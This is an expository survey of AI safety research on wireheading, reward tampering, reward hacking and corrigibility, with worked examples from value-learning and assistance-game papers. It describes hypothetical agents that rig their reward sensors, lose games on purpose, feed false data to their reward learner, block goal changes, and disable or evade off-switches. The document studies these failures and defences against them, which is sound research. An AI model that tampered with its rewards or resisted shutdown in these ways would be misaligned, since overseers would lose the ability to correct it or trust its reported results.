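The agent has two sets of beliefs. Its world model, B, gives the probability B(s | a) that action a leads to state s, and the probability B(r | s) of observing reward r there, with any tampering included. Its beliefs about the goal, C, give each candidate utility function u a prior probability C(u). When a reward r arrives in state s, the agent discards every candidate that would have produced a different reward and scales up the rest:

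C(u | s, r) = C(u) / C(r | s) if u(s) = r, and 0 otherwise

C(r | s) is the total prior probability of the candidates that give s a utility of r. For simplicity, the agent takes one action and receives one reward.

### Why a faked reward looks like good news

The agent values an action by the utility function it expects to believe in once the reward has arrived:

V(a) = Σₛ Σᵣ B(s | a) × B(r | s) × Σᵤ C(u | s, r) × u(s)

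The last sum is the average utility of s according to the candidates that survive. But a candidate survives only if it gives s a utility of exactly r, so the average is always r. Putting r in place of the last sum leaves

V(a) = Σₛ Σᵣ B(s | a) × B(r | s) × r

This is the expected observed reward. The candidate utility functions no longer appear in it, so the agent ranks its actions exactly as a plain reward maximiser would.

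Suppose the agent can steer the game to a final position it has never seen the judge score. Three candidates give this position −1, 0 and 1, and the agent thinks they are equally likely.

| Plan | Reward it predicts | What it expects to believe afterwards | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the position and leave the sensor alone | −1, 0 or 1, with equal chances | The position is worth −1, 0 or 1, with equal chances | 0 |
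| Reach the position and make the sensor report 1 | 1 for certain | The position is worth 1 | 1 |

The agent reprograms the sensor to give a reward of 1 because it expects the faked reward to convince it that the position is good. It does this even though it correctly predicts that it will reprogram the sensor and does not value the number for its own sake.

In the paper's example, the agent loses the game on purpose. It can reach either a neutral position, which both candidates value at 0, or a lost one. The correct candidate, with a prior probability of 2/3, assigns the loss a value of −1, while a mistaken candidate, with a probability of 1/3, assigns it 1. Under the agent's present beliefs, losing is worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so it should choose the neutral position. But if it loses and fakes a reward of 1, only the mistaken candidate remains, and the plan has a value of 1. No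 reward could raise the value of the neutral position, because both candidates assign it 0.

The agent's formula for updating uses the observed reward as if it were the inner one, so the agent still treats the reward as evidence after rigging the sensor. A person who had rigged a judge's scoreboard would not make this mistake. The agent could avoid it if it knew how likely each observed reward was for each inner reward, because it would then know that a rigged sensor reports 1 whatever the judge decides. According to the paper, this would probably solve the problem directly, but designers are unlikely to be able to supply the information. They would have to recognise tampering in the agent's internal description of the world, which may be as hard to read as a neural network.

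### Why the agent cannot just use its present beliefs

The chess agent scores its plans with the utility function it will believe in later. The argument that an agent won't wirehead therefore doesn't apply to it, because that argument relies on the agent using its current utility function. Using the current one would stop the agent from faking rewards, but it would also remove its reason to learn.

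*Value learners and wireheading* uses a drone delivering a sandwich to illustrate the problem. The drone gives equal weight to two utility functions, one that rewards delivery to your home and one that rewards delivery to your workplace, and it can find out where you are at a small loss of utility. Suppose a correct delivery is worth 1 and finding out subtracts 0.05. A delivery to either place is worth 0.5 under the drone's current mixture of the two functions, so finding out first lowers the value to 0.45. The same plan is worth 0.95 under the function the drone will have after finding out.

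An agent that always used its present mixture would also have a slightly different goal after every reward. Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, compare it to a person who keeps making dentist's appointments and cancelling them at the last moment. Like the robot that cleaned the wrong floor, the agent would also have a reason to block any goal change it foresaw, perhaps even by incapacitating whoever provides the evidence. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, describes the general conflict, in which an agent that follows its current values while it learns its future ones has a motive to manipulate the learning.

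A recent method uses the agent's current values only to decide which experiences to learn from. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) treat each surprising new experience as a proposed change to the agent. Their method trains two copies of the learner, one with the experience and one without, and scores the behaviour of both using the agent's current estimate of long-term reward. It keeps the experience only if the copy that learned from it scores at least as well as the other.

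In one test world, the agent is supposed to push a box upwards, but a cell at the bottom gives a spurious 5 points. An ordinary learner triggers the cell repeatedly and moves the box down. The filtered learner rejects the experiences that would teach it to do this. Across four gridworlds and three simulated robots, the filtered learner did the intended task about as well as an agent trained on the true reward.

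The method works only if the agent's current value estimates are already roughly right. Opryshko and colleagues first train the agent on data free of reward hacking. In a gridworld where a bucket makes every cell look like a watered tomato, they also supply a world model that stays accurate despite the bucket. If the agent's estimates are always within ε of the true value, the filter never rejects an experience that would improve true performance by more than 2ε. But nothing guarantees that ε is small, and an agent that has not learned what winning means has no accurate estimates to start from.

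### A rule about which actions the agent may take

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* keeps the agent's way of valuing actions and restricts its choice of actions instead. The agent may take an action only if, in every state s that the action might lead to, its two sets of beliefs predict the same rewards:

B(r | s) = C(r | s) for every reward r

The agent uses its world model to predict which rewards the sensor will report, and its beliefs about the goal to predict which rewards an honest judge would give. Tampering usually makes the two predictions differ. The paper calls an action "consistency preserving" if they match.

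The proof that this removes the incentive takes three steps. First, write out the update inside the formula for V(a), so that each term contains

B(r | s) × C(u) / C(r | s)

for the candidates with u(s) = r. Next, for any action that passes the test, B(r | s) equals C(r | s), so the two cancel and leave C(u). Finally, each candidate gives the state exactly one reward, so adding up over all rewards counts each candidate once. The result is

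V(a) = Σₛ Σᵤ B(s | a) × C(u) × u(s)

The agent no longer uses the observed reward to choose among the actions open to it. It ranks states by its prior beliefs about their true utility, so it gains nothing by changing the sensor's reading.

In the example with three equally likely candidates, an honest judge would give −1, 0 and 1 with equal chances.

| What the agent does to the sensor | Predicted chances of −1, 0 and 1 | Does it pass? |
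|---|---|---|
| Leaves it alone | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | Yes |
| Makes it always report 1 | 0, 0, 1 | No |
| Makes it always report 0 | 0, 1, 0 | No |
| Makes it swap 1 and −1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | Yes |

The rule blocks the faked win but allows the swap, because swapping two equally likely rewards leaves the predicted chances unchanged. The swap has the same value as honesty, 0, so the agent has no reason to prefer it. In the example where the agent lost on purpose, under the rule it chooses between an honest loss, worth −1/3, and a neutral position, worth 0, so it no longer loses deliberately. The paper says that the swap and the constant 0 would pass there too, but by its own definition neither does in the lost position. An honest judge would give −1 with probability 2/3, whereas the swapped sensor would report it with probability 1/3 and the constant sensor never would.

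The agent can still learn under this rule, which the paper compares to looking for milk in the fridge. Deciding to look should not change your belief that there is milk, but seeing the milk should. An agent that fakes its reward is like someone who holds a picture of milk in front of their eyes as they open the door.

The repaired agent avoids tampering only because of the rule, not out of foresight. The equivalence with expected reward also holds for permitted actions, so the agent is in effect a reward maximiser with fewer options. If the designer removed the rule, it would go back to faking rewards.

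### A toy experiment and four assumptions

The paper tests the rule in a small world with 20 states. Each state combines one of five inner states with one of four sensor settings. The sensor can report the reward accurately, reverse its sign, always report −3, or always report 3. Rewards are whole numbers from −3 to 3, and there are ten candidate utility functions. The agent picks the state it wants.

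A reward maximiser always picked a state in which the sensor reported 3. The restricted agent first had to work out its prior over the ten candidates. The designer gave it two states in which the sensor was certainly honest, and it found the prior that best explained the rewards its world model predicted there. For instance, if each candidate gave a different reward in an honest state, a predicted 20 per cent chance of one reward would mean a 20 per cent prior for the candidate that gave it. One state could not be enough because there were ten candidates and only seven possible rewards, but the agent recovered the prior to high precision from two well-chosen states. It then chose only among actions that passed the test. Under most settings these were all honest, and the test usually excluded even the reversed sensor because the candidates were not equally likely.

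The experiment confirms the algebra but says little about a realistic agent, since the designer supplied the candidates, the honest states and an accurate world model. The result itself rests on four assumptions:

- **Consistent beliefs.** In any state where the agent has not tampered, its two sets of beliefs predict the same rewards.
- **A permitted action.** At least one action passes the test.
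- **No accidental corruption.** The observed reward equals the inner reward unless the agent deliberately interferes.
- **A suitable prior.** The designer can supply a set of candidate utility functions, with probabilities, that satisfies the first assumption.

The second assumption is demanding because an action fails if it could lead to even one state where the predictions disagree, however unlikely that state is. An agent that assigns every action a one-in-a-million chance of ending with a jammed sensor would have no permitted actions. The paper leaves open whether the test could apply on average over states instead.

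It also leaves open how to find a suitable prior. One difficulty is that a candidate utility function could equal whatever the sensor reports. Like the camera model in Cohen's example, such a candidate would fit every reward the agent will ever see. The paper suggests that this candidate's prior probability might be too small to matter. Extending the proof to agents that take many actions is also an open problem.

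### Beliefs that stay balanced on average

An action that passes the test does not change, on average, what the agent expects to believe about its goal. Armstrong proposed this principle, called conservation of expected ethics, and then pointed out its weakness in *Conservation of Expected Ethics isn't enough* (2016). He imagines an AI that learns from people's answers to questions. The AI could build a robot that rewires people at random to answer one way or the other, or one that predicts their answers and rewires them to say the opposite. If both answers were equally likely beforehand, they still are, so the principle allows both robots.

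The swapped sensor is harmless to an agent that acts once, but an agent that later acts on what it has learned might benefit from a swap. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives a chess example. A coin toss decides which side the agent plays, and its goal is for that side to win. Before the toss, the agent can reverse the goal, so that it will aim for its opponent to win. Whether or not it does this, the goal is equally likely to be a win for White or a win for Black, so the agent's expected beliefs stay the same. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so against an equal opponent the agent might achieve its goal half the time if it leaves the goal alone and almost always if it reverses it.

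Armstrong and colleagues therefore propose a stronger condition, that the learning process be "uninfluenceable". The true goal must be a fact about the world that the agent's actions can reveal but not determine. Their example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and adopts the answer as a goal. If the parents are certain to agree, the answer reveals a goal that was already settled, whichever parent the child asks. If each parent's answer is an independent coin toss, the odds of each career are the same whichever parent the child asks, but when the parents disagree, the choice of parent determines the career. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", it can choose its own goal, and it asks the mother because banking is worth 10 and medicine is worth 1.

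### States that misreport the reward whatever the agent intends

The third assumption, that rewards are accurate unless the agent interferes, fails for a household robot whose reward sensor short-circuits when it steps into the shower. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) models such cases by giving each state a true reward and a corruption function that turns it into the reward the agent observes. In the shower, the function returns 1 whatever the true reward is.

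Their first result is that no agent can do reliably well if every pattern of true rewards and corruption is possible. For every world there is a mirror world, in which each true reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption changes to compensate. The agent observes the same rewards in both worlds, so it behaves the same way, and the more true reward it gets in one, the less it gets in the other.

Suppose the robot observes a reward of 1 in the shower and 0.3 when it bakes cakes, and has 100 steps to spend.

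| Plan | True reward if both readings are honest | True reward in the mirror world | Largest shortfall from the best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the shower | 100 | 0 | 70 |
| Bake cakes | 30 | 70 | 70 |
| Spend half the time on each | 65 | 35 | 35 |

Splitting the time halves the largest possible shortfall, and by the theorem, no policy can reduce the worst case further. Greater intelligence would not help, just as it would not in the box and camera models.

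The second result concerns agents that, like the chess agent, use reward only as evidence about the true reward. Everitt and colleagues make the task much easier by assuming that only a few states are corrupt, most states have a fairly high true reward, and the agent can go anywhere and stay there. Even so, such an agent can do as badly as one that maximises observed reward. Once it has visited every state, it settles on the one whose reading seems the best sign of a high true reward. But the same readings are always possible in a world where that state has the lowest true reward and another has the highest, and such a world needs only two corrupt states. With ten states that could be corrupt, the agent could lose 0.9 out of a possible 1 at every step, for ever.

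The consistency test would be little help here because it compares the agent's own predictions, and before its first shower the robot has no reason to predict a false reading.

### Choosing at random among good options

An agent with no other source of information can limit the damage by optimising less hard. A quantilising agent finds all the states whose observed reward is above some threshold, picks one of them at random and stays there. If corrupt states are rare among the high-scoring ones, it will probably pick an honest one. Under the same easy conditions, and with the best threshold, Everitt and colleagues prove that the average loss per step is at most

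1 − (1 − √(q/n))²

where q is the number of corrupt states and n the number of states. If one state in a thousand is corrupt, this is about 0.06.

The experiment used a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile showed a reward of 1 but was worth 0, while one, two or four goal tiles showed their true reward of 0.9. The table gives average rewards over 100 runs of a million steps for Q-learning (a standard method that learns the value of each action from reward) and for a quantilising agent with a threshold of 0.2.

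| Honest goal tiles | Q-learning, observed | Q-learning, true | Quantilising, observed | Quantilising, true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.01 | 0.84 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.93 | 0.59 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.01 | 0.92 | 0.74 |

When there are several goals, the two agents earn nearly the same observed reward, although one of them earns almost no true reward. The quantilising agent's true reward varied widely between runs because it sometimes picked the corrupt tile and stayed there. With four goals, an agent that chose evenly among the five high-scoring tiles would average a true reward of 0.72, close to the measured result.

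Random choice makes tampering less likely but gives the agent no way to recognise it. *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* (Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues, 2019) shows that an agent can find the corrupt states and learn the best policy if the corruption is sufficiently "spiky", so that false rewards stand out from those around them.

### Why feedback from outside the state helps

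In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns the reward of a state only while it is in that state, so no other feedback contradicts a corrupt state that exaggerates its own reward. Everitt and colleagues propose decoupled feedback, in which the agent can also learn about a state from elsewhere. For example, the robot could ask someone in the kitchen what they think of it standing in the shower.

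The smallest example has two states, each with a true reward of 0 or 1. The agent knows that at most one state gives false readings.

| Feedback | Readings in state 1 | Readings in state 2 | Possible true rewards of states 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | State 1 is worth 0 | State 2 is worth 1 | 0 and 0, 0 and 1, or 1 and 1 |
| Decoupled | State 1 is worth 0, state 2 is worth 1 | State 1 is worth 0, state 2 is worth 1 | 0 and 1 |

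With ordinary feedback, the agent can't tell which reading is false. Decoupled feedback gives it the same readings of both rewards from each state. Those readings could be wrong only if both states were corrupt, which the agent knows is impossible.

According to the general theorem, the agent can learn every true reward if it can observe each state either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q states, where q is the maximum number of corrupt states. If at most two states are corrupt, five observing states are enough, because at least three of the five readings are correct. Here the agent's reasoning does protect it, because it has evidence outside the corrupt states' control.

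How well a training method meets this condition depends on where its evidence comes from. Ordinary reward meets it only if nothing is corrupt. A supervisor's careful evaluations can meet it if the agent receives them in the laboratory. Stories can too, because they can describe any situation from almost anywhere. Watching a supervisor act is a borderline case, since actions mostly reveal the value of nearby states. Everitt and colleagues construct an example in which an agent always misreads its supervisor's actions in one state, gets no evidence about that state from anywhere else, and ends up staying there permanently.

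*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) turned the idea into practical training methods. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one and asks a supervisor to rate the other. The rating changes only how often the agent will choose the rated action.

Suppose the supervisor rates useful work at 1 and pressing a certain button at −1, but pressing the button adds 10 to whatever rating arrives. In ordinary training, the agent receives ratings for what it does, so work gets 1, pressing gets 9, and the agent learns to press. With decoupled approval, the agent asks for a rating of an action chosen independently of the one it takes, so a press adds 10 to the rating of whichever action it asked about. Work is rated 11 and pressing 9 when the agent presses the button, and 1 and −1 when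 it doesn't, so work is rated 2 higher in both cases. In a three-dimensional simulated world built for studying tampering, agents trained with standard methods learned to tamper, while the decoupled agents avoided it and still did the task well.

The guarantee holds only if tampering shifts every rating by the same amount. If the button replaced all ratings with a constant, the agent would learn nothing from them. If it raised only the rating for pressing the button, the agent could learn to press it. The supervisor must also understand the situation well enough to judge an action by its long-term effects.

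The theorem about observers has a similar limit, because it assumes that corruption is fixed to particular states. Everitt and colleagues leave open what happens if the agent can change the corruption itself, for instance by building a delusion box. A sensor that gave false readings wherever the agent went would corrupt every observer at once, so a majority vote would support the false reading.

Everitt and Hutter add that a patient agent might deliberately feed false data to the system that learns its reward function. Suppose the agent loses 1 point per step by doing this for 50 steps, until the system accepts the data, and then gains an extra 0.4 points per step. It would recover its losses after another 125 steps, so it would feed the system false data if it had a long enough future.

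## Lavaland: reasoning from a badly written reward to the intended one

The chess agent and the robot in the shower went wrong because their rewards were false. An agent can also do the wrong thing when it receives exactly the reward its designer wrote and leaves every sensor alone. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives the example of a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars help regulate the flow among human drivers. The designer wants short journeys and uses average speed as the proxy. A program trained to maximise average speed stops its cars on motorway on-ramps. Traffic already on the motorway speeds up, but the cars stuck on the ramps never arrive.

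Average speed really has risen, so no part of the measurement chain has failed. Premise 3, that the written goal is the intended one, is false, so the argument against wireheading offers no protection. The true reward in this simulator is the negative of total journey time, and by that measure the result was about 25 times worse than ordinary driving.

### When a proxy is safe to optimise

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out when a designer can optimise a proxy without this risk. They call a proxy hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

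J_proxy(π) > J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) < J_true(π′)

where J is the average total reward that a policy earns. If no such pair exists, a change that raises the proxy can never lower the true reward.

In their example, a robot either cleans or leaves each of three rooms (an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen), and each room has a value.

| True values (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Proxy values | Hackable? | Reason |
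|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No | The missing room is worth no more than either of the others |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes | The attic alone outscores the bedroom and kitchen together |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No | Any two rooms really are worth more than any one |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes | The attic and bedroom outscore the kitchen, which is worth more |

Even an unhackable proxy may not produce everything the designer wants. In the first row, the robot gets the maximum proxy reward by cleaning the attic and bedroom, so it has no reason to clean the kitchen.

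The first row is also safe only because the robot never acts at random. Suppose one robot always cleans the attic and bedroom but never the kitchen. It scores 2 on both the proxy and the true reward. Another always cleans the attic and kitchen but randomly skips the bedroom one day in 20, so it averages 1.95 on the proxy and 2.95 on the true reward. The first robot scores higher on the proxy but lower on the true reward, so the proxy is hackable once random behavior is allowed.

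Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. If random policies are allowed, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if either the proxy or the true reward gives all policies the same value. Considering only policies that nearly maximise the proxy does not help, as the score of 1.95 out of 2 suggests. Useful unhackable proxies always exist for a finite set of policies, but this guarantee does not cover an agent that can vary its behaviour smoothly, because it has infinitely many policies to choose from.

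The definition is very strict because a single pair of policies makes a proxy hackable, however small the loss and however unlikely the agent is to find them. It also counts harmless pairs, in which a policy with a poor proxy score would do much good. Skalse and colleagues note that a robot is very unlikely to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes, and they accept that an agent will not necessarily hack a proxy that is hackable.

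### Proxies that work for ordinary behaviour

If nearly every practical proxy fails a definition, the definition cannot separate better proxies from worse ones. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore compare the agent with a base policy, an ordinary way of behaving that the designer has in mind, such as typical human driving. They call a proxy reasonable if it correlates with the true reward in the situations that the base policy reaches. It is hackable if a policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the base policy.

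Average speed meets both conditions. In normal traffic, higher speeds go with shorter journeys. The correlation no longer holds when cars stop indefinitely on the ramps, which human drivers rarely do.

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a limit on the damage. Let r be the correlation between the two rewards under the base policy, and measure each gain over the base policy in standard deviations. Then

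true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

Here χ² measures how far the agent's mix of situations and actions departs from that of the base policy. Suppose r is 0.6 and the agent raises the proxy by 2. If χ² is 4, the true reward rises by at least 0.67. If χ² is 9, it could fall by as much as 0.67. The same proxy score is safer when the agent reaches it through less unusual behaviour, so the method subtracts a penalty for unusual behaviour from the proxy.

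They tested this in the traffic simulator and several other settings. In a simulated pandemic, the proxy left out the political damage from lockdowns. In a simulator of diabetes patients, it prioritized keeping insulin costs low over the patient's health. The table gives the median true reward, where higher is better.

| What the agent maximised | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Diabetes (thousands) |
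|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (base policy) | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| The proxy alone | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| The proxy, with a standard penalty for unusual actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 |
| The proxy, with a χ² penalty for unusual situations and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| The true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

The standard penalty, which developers use when they train language models on human feedback, did little to help the diabetes patients. A slightly smaller dose of insulin is not an unusual action, but many such doses lead to very unusual glucose levels. The figures are for the best penalty strength in each case, which the experimenters could identify because they had the true reward, but a designer who had the true reward would not need a proxy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) instead uses feedback to correct the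 proxy itself, and proves that the corrected proxy is not hackable in Laidlaw and colleagues' sense.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, are more pessimistic about any fixed reward that depends only on outcomes. They calculate how much information a designer would have to supply to make such a reward safe for a very capable agent:

bits needed ≥ D / p

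D compares the lowest acceptable result with the result of optimising an arbitrary reward. For a threshold of 0.5 and an arbitrary result of 0.01 (with an allowance for variation), D is about 2.3 bits. The other term, p, is the agent's chance of bringing about the most achievable outcome if it tries, averaged over the environments it might be in. If p is one in a million, the designer must supply at least 2.3 million bits, because a reward that identifies one safe outcome is useless if that outcome turns out to be impossible.

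The theorem assumes that the value of each outcome is independent of the others, so an agent that learns one blackout is bad learns nothing about a slightly longer one. Marklund and colleagues relax this by letting the agent generalise within groups of similar outcomes. They argue that p would stay about as small, since similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together. That is doubtful for broad groups, because a capable agent can nearly always bring about some future in which the power stays on. If it could generalise across all such futures, p would be close to 1 and the bound would fall to 2.3 bits.

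They also prove that an agent held close to a harmless starting policy can improve on it with very little information about the true reward. This agrees with Laidlaw and colleagues' results, but keeping the agent close to that policy gives up much of what a more capable agent could do. Alternatively, the agent can optimise freely but be uncertain whether the reward it was given is the true one.

### The written reward as evidence

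*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) describes a hypothetical engineer, Alice, who writes a reward for a robot called Rob. She wants Rob to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass where it can. Alice expects only grass and dirt, so her reward has no penalty for lava. If Rob treats the reward as its goal and later comes to lava, it may drive straight in.

Rob could instead treat the reward as evidence of what Alice wanted on the maps she had in mind. On a map without lava, a reward with a heavy penalty for lava would have produced the same behaviour as the one she wrote. Her choice is therefore no evidence of how she felt about lava, and Rob should not conclude that she was indifferent to it.

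The reward for a path is a weighted sum of its features, such as the number of grass tiles it crosses. Rob works out the probability of each possible set of true weights:

P(w | w̃, M) ∝ [exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)] × P(w)

- **w** is a candidate for the true weights, **w̃** is the set of weights Alice wrote, and **M** is the training map.
- **φ̃** is the average feature count of the paths Rob would take on the training map if it followed w̃. The product w·φ̃ is the value of those paths if w is the true reward.
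- **β** is Rob's estimate of Alice's skill. At 0, her reward tells Rob nothing. At a high value, Rob assumes that she chose almost the best reward available.
- **Z(w)** adds up the same exponential for every reward Alice could have written. It prevents a candidate from gaining probability merely because it gives all behaviour a high score.
- **P(w)** is the prior probability of the candidate.

Suppose Alice could have written either "avoid grass" or "seek grass". On the training map, "avoid grass" leads to a path with no grass tiles and "seek grass" to a path with two. She wrote "avoid grass", and β is 1. Rob starts with four equally likely candidates.

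| True weight on grass | True weight on lava | Prior | Chance that Alice would write "avoid grass" | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −10 | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.32 |
| −1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.32 |
| −1 | +10 | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.32 |
| +1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.04 |

Alice's reward is strong evidence against the last candidate but, as with the box and camera models, doesn't distinguish between the other three. This ambiguity can serve as a warning, but only if Rob plans cautiously. The average weight on lava is 0, so if Rob maximised expected reward, it would cross a lava tile to save three steps at 1 point each.

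Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have Rob judge each plan by its worst case among the likely candidate rewards, much as Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent does. If lava is worth −10, the shortcut leaves Rob 7 points worse off than the detour, so Rob takes the detour.

Z(w) takes a lot of computation because Rob has to work out how it would have behaved under every reward Alice might have written. One approximation uses a random sample of those rewards. Another has Rob behave as if it had watched an expert give β demonstrations, each following the path that the reward Alice wrote would produce in training.

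### The lava experiment

The experiment used grid maps. The training map was 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, apart from the targets. The test map was 66.5 per cent dirt, 28.5 per cent grass and 5 per cent lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared how often lava was touched by Rob and by a robot that took the written reward literally.

| Condition | What the robot detects | How the written reward can mislead it |
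|---|---|---|
| Side effect | A separate indicator for each terrain, including lava | The weight on lava is arbitrary |
| Conflicting sensors | Readings from two sensors that always agree in training | On lava, one sensor indicates grass and the other the target |
| Raw readings | 50 numbers for each tile | A formula fitted to the known terrains gives lava an arbitrary value |
| Classifier | The same 50 numbers, sorted into the three known terrains | The classifier may label lava as the target |

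In the first two conditions, Rob reliably avoided the lava, while the literal robot often drove into it. When the sensor readings conflicted, Rob went to a target that registered on both sensors. Results were similar with the raw readings, although Alice had forgotten that lava might exist and no single reading indicated it. Rob still kept away because rewards that penalised lava fitted her choice as well as the reward she wrote.

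The classifier condition was much harder for both robots. The classifier forces every tile into a known category, so Rob has less evidence that lava is something new when he evaluates the tile.

Rob's caution would also make it avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold because, as with lava, the new thing is terrible under one of its candidate reward functions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that a robot will eventually have to ask its designer about such cases.

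### Wrong beliefs about the designer

Inverse reward design needs Rob to have an accurate model of Alice rather than a written reward that matches the intended one, so it relies on premise 2 instead of premise 3. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) lists what the method takes as known: the reward Alice wrote, the rewards she could have written, and how a robot would behave under each.

The true reward must also be among Rob's candidates. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that it probably would not be if Rob represented terrain by its colour, as amounts of red, green and blue. Suppose lava is pure red, grass is pure green, and the target is yellow, an equal mixture of the two. If the reward is a weighted sum of the colour values, the reward for the target must equal the rewards for lava and grass added together. Any candidate that gives the target 1 and grass −0.2 must therefore give lava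 1.2. Worst-case planning cannot help, because every candidate that fits Alice's reward gives lava a higher reward than the target.

*The Specification Trap* (2025) takes this objection further. A robot of this kind can be unsure which utility function a person has, but it always assumes the person has one. If some human values cannot be weighed against each other on a single scale, as the philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued, then every utility function the robot considers is wrong.

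Rob can also be wrong about Alice's skill. Suppose the fourth candidate in the example was the true one, and Alice typed a minus sign by mistake. With β at 1, Rob still gives the true candidate a 4 per cent chance. With β at 5, the chance falls to about 1 in 66,000, and Rob would probably drop the candidate from its worst-case planning. The formula assigns large mistakes a much lower probability than small ones, but a typing error can be of any size.

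### Learning from a person who gives orders

A robot that works with a person can keep learning after the designer has finished. In an assistance game, also called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a person and a robot both try to maximise the same reward, but only the person knows what it is. The robot infers the reward from what the person does.

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) study a version in which the person gives orders and the robot decides whether to follow them. They prove that if the robot's model is right, acting on its best estimate of the reward does at least as well on average as always obeying. If the person sometimes gives poor orders, the robot does better, but only by sometimes disobeying.

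The result changes when the model omits something the person cares about. Suppose a robot assumes that people value drinks by size alone, at a fixed amount per millilitre that may be positive or negative. The best drink is then always the largest or the smallest, so when someone orders a medium because it fits their car's cup holder, the robot treats the order as a mistake and brings something else.

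In simulations with ten possible actions, Milli and colleagues found that robots with missing features disobeyed too often and could do worse than robots that always obeyed. Robots with irrelevant extra features obeyed more than they needed to, but still did better than robots that always obeyed. A designer who is unsure which features matter should therefore include extra ones.

They also propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys the first ten orders and checks how often its model would have led it to follow a first order. If the rate is not close to 100%, the robot concludes that its model is wrong and keeps obeying. The test improved the results of robots with missing features and did not worsen those of the others.

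*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a robot that would pass such a test and still do harm. The robot represents a good action and a bad one as the same action. The person always orders the good one, and the robot predicts every order perfectly, but once it acts for itself, it carries out the bad one every time.

### A true goal that the person cannot communicate

A robot may have the right candidates and features and still misread the person. In an example from *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026), a person and a robot build a shape from four blocks, two of which are already stacked. The person wants both remaining blocks at the side, but the robot thinks the person may want one at the side and one on top.

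The person goes first. Somebody building alone would have to start at the side to make the first shape, but could start in either place to make the second. A block at the side therefore doubles the odds of the first shape. If the robot began with a probability of b for that shape, it now has

2b / (1 + b)

Starting from 0.3, this gives 0.46, so the robot still considers the second shape more likely and puts its block on top. If the person starts on top instead, the robot puts its block at the side. Either way, they build the wrong shape. Whenever b is below one third, the person cannot get the right shape, even though the robot considers that shape possible and understands the blocks perfectly.

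The robot goes wrong by assuming that the person builds as if alone. A person who wanted the second shape and was thinking about the robot would start on top, because that would make the robot surer where to put its own block. A robot that expects people to choose their moves partly as signals can conclude that a block at the side means the first shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this works in games where each goal has its own signal and the person loses nothing by sending it, but many tasks don't meet those conditions.

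### An error outside the robot's uncertainty

A robot that is uncertain about the reward can have a reason to let a person switch it off, because the person's decision to do so is evidence that continuing would be bad. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the person is fallible, the robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain. *The Veto Variable* (2026) adds that uncertainty is not enough, because it must also be well calibrated, and because a robot with another source of the same information may prefer to disable the switch, consult that source and then decide.

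Carey shows how a single programming error can make such a robot fail. The person's reward depends on a number θ, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The robot knows the formula for the reward but not the value of θ. In 10 per cent of cases, a programmer has typed 2 + 52θ instead of 2 − 52θ.

| Action | If θ is 0 | If θ is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Risky action, true reward | 2 | −50 |
| Risky action, by the faulty formula | 2 | 54 |
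| Safe action | 1 | 1 |

The faulty robot takes the risky action whatever θ is, so nothing it learns from the person could change its choice. In 5 per cent of cases it loses 50, which lowers the average by 2.5. The other cases are worth at most 2 each, so they add no more than 1.9. The average is therefore negative, whatever orders the person gives.

Ordering the faulty robot to shut down does not help, because it expects to earn 54 by carrying on. The person does better if a separate piece of code forces the shutdown. They can then order the safe action and switch off any robot that disobeys, which earns 1 in 90 per cent of cases and 0 in the rest. But this works only if the robot cannot find a way around the forced shutdown.

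Milli and colleagues' theorem does not cover this robot, because the theorem assumes that a robot's beliefs about the reward are correct. This robot is uncertain about θ but certain about the sign. Suppose it had instead assigned a 10 per cent chance to a sign error, and knew that the person gives the wrong order one time in 200. After an order to take the safe action, it would be about 91 per cent sure that the risky action would lose 50, and it would obey.

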